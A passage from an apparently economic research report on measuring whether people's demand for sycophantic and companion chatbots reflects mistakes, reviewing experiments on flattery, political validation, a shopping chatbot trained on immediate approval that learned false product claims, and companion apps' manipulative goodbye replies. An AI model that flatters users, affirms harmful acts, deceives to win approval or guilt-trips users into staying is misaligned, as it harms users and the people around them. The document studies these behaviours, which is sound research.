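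The data come from adult volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and short videos have since become far more common. The surveys also walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the limits without this guidance would have had less effect.

### What commitment and abstention can miss

Demand for a commitment device reveals only the bias that people know they have. Someone who is sure they'll close the app at eleven every night won't pay for a lock, even if they often fail. *Digital Addiction* found a modest gap between people's actual bias and the bias they knew about. The comparison group underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, which implies that people underrated their temptation by a quarter. But only 5% of participants already used an app to limit their phone use, so a researcher who looked only at existing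 demand would have missed most of the problem.

Take-up can also overstate how much people want to limit themselves. Carrera and colleagues showed in 2021 that people sometimes accept a commitment contract out of confusion or to please the experimenter. Those explanations are less likely when people keep resetting their own limits for twelve weeks.

The evidence of such demand among chatbot users is limited. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive use, including how they had tried to recover. Some users clearly want to restrain themselves, but posts from people who chose to write about addiction can't show how many.

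Commitment devices are better suited to excess time than to flattery. The baker believed her plan was good, so she had no reason to block praise for it. Her bias was a false belief, and a test has to change that belief to detect the bias.

Paying people to abstain reaches some who would never restrain themselves. It shows how much money they would accept to stop, and afterwards they can judge life without the product from experience. Researchers can ask people how much they would want for another month of abstaining, both before and after the first month. If the amount falls, people may have discovered that the product was worth less to them than they thought. But their habit may also have faded, as it partly did after the bonus, or they may have found a substitute. A short trial may overstate the product's value, because people may still miss it and not yet have found anything else to do.

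Well-being scores are a further check. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

### Before and after information

If information does nothing but correct a mistake, the resulting change in what people will pay measures b. This condition is hard to meet because, as Allcott and Sunstein worry, an "information" treatment may also subtly persuade. The warning labels tested by Ibrahim and colleagues made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, but this could be because the labels corrected a belief about flattery or just because a warning sounds disapproving. One way to separate the two is to show the same label to people who already know what it says. If their demand also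 falls, the label is affecting demand by some means other than informing people.

A simpler check is to ask users how often the chatbot's advice proved right, or how many hours they spent with it last month, and compare their answers with the records. This can show that users are wrong, but not that the error matters to them. Someone who underestimates their hours by a third might not mind learning the true figure, and might keep using the chatbot as much as before.

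### Ratings now against ratings later

People can also judge the same experience twice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) had participants shop with the help of a chatbot trained on approval given straight after a conversation. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average after deciding what to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and the average rating fell to 2.65. Participants regretted 64% of their decisions. With a second chatbot, trained on judgements made after simulated outcomes, the average rating was 3.69 before the outcome was revealed and 3.71 after, and participants regretted 23% of their decisions.

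The gap is large, but much of it comes from differences in quality that shoppers couldn't see. The first chatbot had learned to make false claims about products, and shoppers don't want a television that lacks the one feature they asked for. The experiment shows that immediate approval can be a poor guide to value, but it provides little evidence about people who can see what they are getting and choose it anyway.

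*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case, because users can see the warmth. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the relationship-seeking versions were still ahead, but by 4 points. A company that tested the two styles for a day would therefore overestimate how much more people would like the warm one a month later.

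Ratings are not in dollars, so they can't give b directly. They also vary a lot from one occasion to the next. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), people rated their regret after individual sessions on social media. About 80% of the variation was between sessions of the same person and only 20% was between people. A single rating the morning after is therefore weak evidence of whether someone generally regrets their use.

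### When users would rather nobody had the product

Some people pay for a product and wish it did not exist. This looks like a plain contradiction between two choices, and so like an internality, but it can be perfectly rational. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured it among college students. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages for students who used each platform:

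| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The researchers ask the other participants on campus to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The students had reason to answer carefully, because the researchers told them that some would get the deals their answers implied. The exact figures still deserve caution, because the order of the two platforms depends on the measure. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes.

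The gap between $55 and −$24 isn't b, because a student who stays on TikTok while everyone else is there may be right that she would be worse off leaving alone than staying. Other people's use keeps her there, so the harm is an externality, and a limit on her own phone could make her worse off. Allcott and colleagues note in their 2026 brief that overuse and this externality can reinforce each other, since one person's overuse gives others more reason to join in.

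A trap can also spoil the information test. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager's education. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. Some parents also read about an experiment in which pupils who had access to AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, and 57% of them preferred a world in which no students used it, compared with 44% of the others. Yet they would pay just as much for the subscription as the other parents, so a researcher who looked only at demand would have concluded that the information didn't matter to them.

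Companion chatbots seem less likely to create a trap of this kind, because giving up a private conversation doesn't cut a user off from a group. Researchers can check this in a trial by asking users how much they would pay for everyone they know to stop using the chatbots.

### The same trial for a chatbot

To adapt *Digital Addiction* to flattery, a researcher could start with a chatbot that has two equally capable modes, one flattering and one plain. The plain mode should be neutral rather than combative, because people might pay to avoid an argument even if they don't care about praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the two by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives and takes no side.

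Researchers could let one random group lock the flattering mode, or cap their minutes in it, starting the next day. They would pay another random group a few dollars for every hour they cut from their use of the mode over three weeks, and keep measuring use after the payments ended. Researchers could then estimate the temptation per hour and the strength of the habit, as they did for phones.

To detect false beliefs, the trial also needs to compare users' answers over time. Right after a chat, users would state the most they would pay for another month of the flattering mode. A month later, half of them would review the decisions they made on the chatbot's advice, and how those turned out, before answering again. The other half would answer again without this review.

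Bursztyn and colleagues' study of parents shows how to get honest answers about how much users value a product. The researchers draw a random sum of money. If a user's stated value is higher than the sum, the user gets the product, and otherwise the user gets the money. Users do best by stating their true value, because overstating it risks getting the product when they would have preferred the money, and understating it risks the reverse.

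Suppose a user says right after a chat that they would pay $8 a month, but says $5 after reviewing a month of outcomes. If the second answer is better informed, then d = 8, v = 5 and b = 3. At a price of $6, the user would subscribe and lose $1 a month.

Some of the $3 drop may be novelty wearing off, which the researcher can measure from the group that answered again without a review. If that group's average also started at $8 and fell to $7, the review can account for only about $2 of the drop. Outcomes also depend on luck. A sound business plan can fail and a foolish one can succeed, so one user's change of mind means little and the researcher has to average over many users.

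The review may be slanted. A list of decisions that went wrong leaves out the bad evenings when praise cheered the user up. That comfort is part of v, so if the review makes people forget it, $5 is too low. But $5 could also be too high, because users judge outcomes with beliefs that the chatbot helped to form. The baker might blame her landlord for the failed shop and still value the chatbot at $5. If she would value it at only $2 once she understood its part in her decision, the true b is $6 and the trial has measured only half of it.

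### When the product changes what people want

All these methods need a stable standard to measure against, and a companion chatbot may change that standard. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using the relationship-seeking versions for a month raised people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100, compared with the colder versions. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later, so repeated use seems to have mattered.

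In January, a woman might be willing to pay $10 a month to avoid becoming someone who spends her evenings with a chatbot. By June, she might be spending them that way and be willing to pay $25 a month to continue. She knows the product better in June, but it had not yet influenced her in January. Both answers can meet Allcott and Sunstein's conditions of being informed, considered, active and made with the long run in mind, so we can't use those conditions to choose between them.

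A change in what someone wants isn't harmful in itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that moral education has aimed to shape desires since Aristotle. They review research suggesting that people form many preferences through what they do and use, and even through being asked about them. Asking users every month how much they value an AI companion may therefore create some of the attachment a trial records. Kanwal and Tran propose judging how a preference changes, for example whether the person endorses the change on reflection and whether manipulation caused it. The manipulation test is useful, but the reflection test helps less because the person reflecting has already changed.

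*Digital Addiction* faced a version of this difficulty. It could not include a full welfare analysis because it was unclear how past use affects people directly. After a long period of less screen time, people might have more peace of mind, or they might regret losing touch with friends.

Sometimes the two answers only seem to conflict. The woman may care about sleep, mood, money and friends in both January and June, and researchers can measure those. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to emotional or social health from four weeks of relationship-seeking AI. If she wants the chatbot more, enjoys it less and is no healthier for it, she has reason to object by the standards she held in either month. Paying her to stop using it for a few weeks would add evidence, but if her wish for it faded, it could have been either a habit she is glad to lose or a real taste that needs practice.

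The chatbot may also make the alternatives worse, as the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes. If this happens to the woman in the example, $25 may be an accurate value in June, because an evening with friends has become hard work. Her b would then be zero, since she chooses correctly among the options she now has, but she could still be worse off than in January. Herrnstein's workaholic is in the same position. A trial can detect this harm only by tracking users' lives as a whole, including how much they enjoy other people's company, and comparing them with the lives of similar people who never had the chatbot.

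If January and June still conflict after these checks, b has no single value. A researcher can report both figures, −$10 and $25, but choosing one as the true value would again make the result depend on the observer's own taste.

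## Flattering agreement: what experiments show about preference and harm

None of the main experiments on flattering chatbots measures b in dollars. Researchers have instead studied the simpler questions of whether people like flattery enough to come back for it and whether it leaves them worse off. The results seem to conflict. In several experiments, people preferred a flattering chatbot even though it made them surer of themselves and, after a quarrel, less willing to apologise. In another, a sycophantic chatbot made people's answers more accurate, and they slightly disliked a version that flattered more. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared flattery with different things.

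### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues began by counting how often chatbots side with their users. They sent three kinds of message to eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They then took the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and worked out the share that approved:

- For 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 percentage points above that of human advisers, who approved in 39% of cases.
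- For 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and where readers had decided that they did, the models approved in 51% of cases.
- For 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues sum this up by saying that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That number is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it appears to be a gap in percentage points. On general advice, AI affirmed users about 87% of the time and humans about 39%, a wider gap than "49% more often" suggests. But the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers chose posts where readers had condemned the poster. A typical model also took an explicit side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, although the researchers report that the finding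 holds when they count implicit approval too.

The choice of human comparison led to an exchange in *Science*, the journal that published the paper. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments show cause and effect but questions the comparison with people. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng points out that people flatter each other too, so highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to what someone hears in ordinary life. Cheng and colleagues reply that the right comparison depends on the role a chatbot plays. Because users often treat it as a neutral outsider, the researchers compared it with outsiders who had no stake in the matter. They got similar results using paid online raters, and they leave open whether close friends would differ more or less from AI.

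This dispute affects estimates of how much more chatbots flatter than people do, but not the experiments on harm, in which both groups got their advice from a model. It also matters for judging what difference a chatbot makes in someone's life, because a user who would otherwise have asked a loyal friend might have heard the same approval.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. The third experiment was the live study of 800 people's own quarrels. The table gives the average effect of approval compared with disapproval, on a scale of 1 to 7.

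| Outcome | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects are smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people know far more about them than the chatbot does. In every experiment, though, people gave higher ratings to the reply that made them less willing to apologise, and were more inclined to come back to it. A company that relied on those ratings would choose the flattering version.

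Whether the reply was warm and chatty or machine-like made no detectable difference to how people judged the quarrel, which suggests that the approval itself swayed them. In the second imagined-quarrel experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. Approval had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

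Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, who bears part of the harm. Of the participants who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view. A user who never apologises may feel no loss, in which case all the harm falls on the other person. The researchers did not survey the other people in the quarrels, so the experiments don't measure how the harm is divided.

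Whether users themselves are harmed depends partly on who was right. In the imagined quarrels, readers had already judged the person to be at fault, so approval was misleading by that standard. Nobody had made such a judgement about the real quarrels. Some participants may have been right to feel wronged, and the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded them to make an apology they didn't owe. The study also had no neutral group, so the measured gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

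An experiment with a neutral chatbot suggests that the effect of criticism may account for a good part of the gap. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and colleagues had 1,099 people consider conflicts after a single conversation with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Those who got the flattering one did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, but it is a reason not to attribute their figures to flattery alone.

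### Three weeks of flattering advice

The same paper's five main studies, with 3,075 participants, also rely on a neutral chatbot. The researchers made it neutral by having a second model remove any approving language from each reply. The flattering version supported the user's views, and both versions had the same instructions on tone.

Early studies in the series help explain why people like flattery. When 228 people rated what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64). They wanted information about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the flattering one reported more emotional support (d = 0.54) and much more recognition (d = 0.73), the two things the first group had mainly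 wanted from people close to them, but no more useful information.

In the next study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to, then talked to one of the chatbots. Those who talked to the flattering one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small.

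The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups had twelve conversations each with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. The researchers picked topics on which flattery could be costly, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They had chosen four main outcomes in advance. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one had no clear effect on three of them:

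- how well people felt that others understood them (d = −0.08);
- their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they might be wrong (d = 0.01);
- how far they rated themselves above the average person (d = 0.06).

It did affect the fourth. People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

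The most concerning result for many has been lower satisfaction with real social contact, which averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one (d = 0.20). People spent as much time with others as before, so they were enjoying that time a little less. The researchers planned this measure but labelled it exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a main outcome, though the difference survived a correction for multiple comparisons.

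The researchers suggest that the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. Among users of the flattering one, the gap was 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, although this kind of analysis can't prove that one caused the other.

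If the drop in social satisfaction is real, it is small and would be hard for users to notice. They consistently found the flattering conversations more helpful than the neutral ones, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice, so they had little reason to connect the chatbot with enjoying time with friends slightly less. However, overall mood didn't differ between users of the flattering and neutral chatbots. The trial also can't show whether people with a flattering chatbot were less socially satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot, because the researchers tracked social satisfaction between the first and last surveys, and the group without a chatbot filled in only those two.

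In the last study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective.

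By the standards of the last section, this choice was active but not well informed, because each participant had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot and knew nothing of any later effect on their friendships. But their stated reasons suggest that many weren't mistaking flattery for good advice. They wanted to feel understood, which is an ordinary wish, and the case for an internality depends on the small social harm that came with it.

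### Political opinions and self-regard

Harm is harder to define in politics, because researchers can't say which view of gun control is mistaken. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes them in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with a chatbot about either gun control or cats and dogs. Some of the political chatbots had instructions to validate the user's view, some had instructions to question it, and some had no special instructions. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

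Short conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a questioning one did the opposite. People preferred the validating chatbot and chose to talk to it. They thought it was unbiased and the questioning one was highly biased. After being flattered, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

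These effects may not all appear in ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising these experiments, note that standard models without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. The rise in self-regard may not last, or may depend on what the flattering chatbot is compared with, since three weeks of flattery produced no clear rise relative to a neutral chatbot. Becoming more certain also doesn't in itself harm the user. Someone who wants to be right about immigration is worse off if a chatbot has made them overconfident, but someone who just enjoys having firm opinions may not be, and any harm is then to other people.

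The third experiment is the most useful for deciding what to do about flattery because it separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which a sycophantic chatbot usually provides together. Some of its 1,183 participants talked to chatbots that supplied facts on one side of the argument, and others to chatbots that only validated or disagreed. Attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from validation.

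Other experiments fit this division. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people looked up ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Slanted information strongly affected their attitudes, while a flattering tone had a smaller effect. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions better than its agreement did, and much better than its compliments.

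People may therefore come back for the validation, while the one-sided facts change their minds. If so, many users don't want the harmful part and get it only because it comes with something they enjoy. The internality would then be limited to people who can see that the facts are one-sided and still prefer them.

### Thirty decisions, most of them for money

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, 1,510 Americans each faced ten of thirty decisions, most with real money at stake. The decisions included investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and giving money to a stranger. They came from an existing collection, which kept the researchers from picking ones that suited a particular result.

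In the giving task, each participant had $3 and could send any part of it to someone else. The amount sent would double, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. Participants first said whether they were leaning towards sending a little or a lot. Some then decided immediately. Others talked for about three minutes before deciding, either to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT or to a more sycophantic version that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

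The researchers compared people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. With the standard chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, as each group moved roughly 0.11 towards the other. The gap would have grown if flattery had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only increase close to statistical significance was in a task that asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

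On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning, but the other 38% seem to have mattered more. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. If someone leans towards generosity but gives less after a chat, their first impulse may have been the better guide to their values. The clearest evidence of benefit comes from tasks with a correct answer, where the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more certain that they had chosen well, but this is weaker evidence of benefit because flattery can also make people more certain.

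The experiment is reassuring about AI advice as a whole, but it also contains evidence that extra flattery makes the advice worse. The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77%, and the gap between the two sides shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. It did not make choices more extreme than they would have been without a chatbot, but it removed nearly all of the standard chatbot's moderating effect. It also reduced errors less than the standard version did, though that difference was not always statistically clear, and it made people more certain of their answers.

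To check whether their standard chatbot was unusually restrained, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more support than opposition to the user's leaning, and about 65% were less one-sided than the standard chatbot. One-sidedness showed no clear upward trend among models released from 2024 onwards. If the slight rise were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. The comparison stops in spring 2026 and covers only first replies to economic decisions, so it can't show how the same models respond to, for example, a user who has just argued with a sister.

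Frequent AI users' choices moved further from their initial preference than those of occasional users, though one might have expected frequent users to be the most easily led. Participants were more eager to consult the chatbot on complex tasks and those with correct answers, where it had the most to offer, and less eager to consult it on moral ones.

### Whether users want more flattery than they get

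Cheng and colleagues argue that because people prefer flattery, developers have little reason to reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users don't want more of it, so demand is unlikely to make chatbots more sycophantic. Both can be right, because users may prefer the current amount of flattery to either less or more.

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again. They found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). Across all versions, 65% wanted the same chatbot again. Extra flattery lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising the share by more than 5 points.

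Naveed and Fain found that participants rated the most sycophantic chatbot no higher than the default, but rated the version told to put accuracy first clearly lower. Participants who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version gave it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The default is already highly agreeable. It validated the user in 78% of replies to a set of social and personal messages, compared with 50% for the accuracy-first version and 94% for the most sycophantic one.

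The experiments suggest that users' approval of a chatbot rises as it becomes more agreeable, levels off at about the amount that current models provide, and may then dip slightly. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and Rathje and colleagues compared validation with disagreement, so both measured the range where users' approval rises. Most participants in the choice study also preferred a flattering chatbot to neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann started from the default level of agreeableness and increased it. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best, in which case companies would have little to gain from adding flattery and something to lose from cutting it.

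The upper part of this curve is less certain than the lower part. Conlon and Schwardmann gave people a reason to answer honestly, because one of their choices could determine which chatbot they met later. But this applied to only 1% of participants, and the later meeting was a three-minute chat about a puzzle. Someone seeking comfort after a break-up might well want more flattery than someone estimating a tax bill. Tastes may also change with use. Over the three-week trial, people felt increasingly well understood by the flattering chatbot, but their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly.

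An average also hides differences between people. If half of users want much more flattery and half want much less, the average may barely move, yet a company could profit by giving each group what it likes. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy in economic advice, and whether developers could tune the level to each user.

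The lower part of the curve is hard to interpret because an accuracy-first chatbot may lose points for disagreeing or for disagreeing coldly. Naveed and Fain changed both at once, so they can't tell which one people disliked. A developer could make a chatbot more candid without losing many users if people disliked only the coldness, but not if they disliked disagreement itself. A later section covers ratings from real conversations, which also test how much flattery users reward.

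### Why the findings on harm differ

The choice of comparison probably explains most of the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, so any useful information it gave counted in its favour. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared flattering advice with neutral advice. Both kinds of advice contained largely the same useful information, so the difference in effect came mainly from the approval. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, which widens the gap further. A flattering chatbot can therefore be better than no chatbot but worse than the same chatbot without the flattery.

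Both can be true in the baker's case. Suppose a chatbot praises her plan but mentions in passing that new shops often run short of cash in their first winter. If she would otherwise have consulted nobody, the chatbot has left her better informed. But it has helped her less than one that examined her sales forecasts would have. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all needs to compare it with using none. A developer deciding how much a chatbot should flatter, or a regulator deciding whether to limit flattery, needs to compare it with a more neutral one.

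The topic also matters. In a tax calculation or an investment decision, a chatbot can supply facts and standard considerations that the user lacks. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account. The most useful thing it could add is the other person's point of view, which the approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to leave out. The number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths was similar, because the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence.

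Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and non-moral tasks. This may not count against this explanation, because their moral tasks involved small sums and strangers, and nobody's character was in question. They accept that flattery could do more damage where a person's identity or ego is at stake.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann observed final decisions, most of them with money at stake. Cheng and colleagues measured how people felt and what they said they would do, but did not check whether they later apologised. Stated intentions can exaggerate an effect, though a few dollars in an experiment may test people's vanity less than a real quarrel with a partner does.

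None of these experiments compared the later behaviour of people who took a real quarrel to an ordinary chatbot with that of people who had no chatbot. The evidence that flattery makes personal advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that people would be better off without the advice.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Evidence on preference | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
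| Cheng and colleagues | Approval with disapproval, in imagined and real quarrels | People rated approval higher and were more inclined to return | People felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends; part of the cost falls on the other person |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Flattering with neutral personal advice, plus a choice that included a challenging chatbot | 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, mostly because they felt understood | Slightly lower satisfaction with social contact after three weeks; no loss of time with others |
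| Rathje and colleagues | Validating with questioning chatbots on politics, plus a chat about pets | People preferred the validating chatbot and thought it unbiased | More extreme and certain attitudes and higher self-regard; whether users lose by this is unclear |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A standard sycophantic chatbot with none, and with a more sycophantic one | People liked extra flattery slightly less | The standard chatbot improved accuracy; extra flattery removed most of its moderating effect |
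| Naveed and Fain | An accuracy-first chatbot with the default and two more sycophantic versions | People liked the accuracy-first version less, and extra flattery no more than the default | No detectable difference in the quality of emails or in how often people changed their opinions |

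## Companion chatbots: what trials show about attachment and harm

Most of the flattery experiments lasted a single conversation, but attachment to a chatbot builds over weeks or months. Researchers need longer trials to find out whether people who come to miss a chatbot are better or worse off for it.

Using AI for company is fairly common. Before their main trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Of those users, 68% had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% to products designed for companionship.

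### How a companion holds attention

A man might talk every night to the same invented character, which has a name, a sense of humour and a made-up past. It remembers that he was dreading a meeting and asks how it went. It also shares personal details of its own, which encourages him to do the same. If he stays away, his phone may show a notification from the character. If he tries to delete his account, he may see a message urging him to stay. Shen and colleagues record that in 2025 Character.AI, a popular app for talking to user-created characters, warned people who were leaving that they would lose "the love that we shared".

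Memory had little effect on how users saw the chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which let only some of the chatbots draw on a user's earlier conversations. Users noticed the difference, but they didn't find the chatbots with memory more engaging, likeable or helpful, and thought of them as only slightly more like a friend (3 points on a scale of 0 to 100).

The chatbot's personality had a much larger effect. The researchers found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship: joking, claiming feelings and experiences, confiding, and showing an interest in the user. They added or subtracted it in set amounts to make five versions, from cold to intensely warm. People rated the warmer versions 14 points higher than the colder ones on how much they seemed like a friend. People with a warm version also thought it was more personalised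 to them, even when it had no memory.

A moderately warm version of the model was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the test model's normal manner and 1 is the warmest version, the moderate version was at 0.5 and the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. An ordinary assistant may therefore already be fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

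People seem to confide more readily with practice. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters were 4 points more comfortable sharing personal information than people who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 9 points. The effect of unprompted messages is harder to assess because none of the trials described below varied them. Shen and colleagues do mention design research that lists notifications among the features that may encourage addictive use.

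Companies also charge for intimacy. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. When Replika, one of the best-known apps, removed its erotic role-play, users reported something like grief. The harm came from losing the product. Attachment gives a company power over users, because the company can change the character, or change its price, and users can't get that character anywhere else.

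### Appeals at goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said they intend to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, users did so between 12% and 23% of the time, and more often in long conversations.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative.

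| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something it had yet to say, or described it physically holding the user back. The audit can't show who intended this. On Character.AI, for instance, users create the characters, and some may be clingy because their creators made them that way.

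To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral reply, 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and between 42 and 63 seconds after the other tactics. The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60, while time rose about sixfold.

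A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral reply. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57, so expected enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

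This is close to the conflict between choices that Allcott and Sunstein look for, since people said they were leaving and then stayed without expecting to enjoy it. But the researchers had told them to say goodbye, so leaving wasn't their own plan. Each delay also costs little. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour and the extra conversation is worth nothing, staying 82 seconds longer costs 46 cents. Staying that much longer every night for a month would cost about $14, though most people would presumably learn to ignore the hint long before then.

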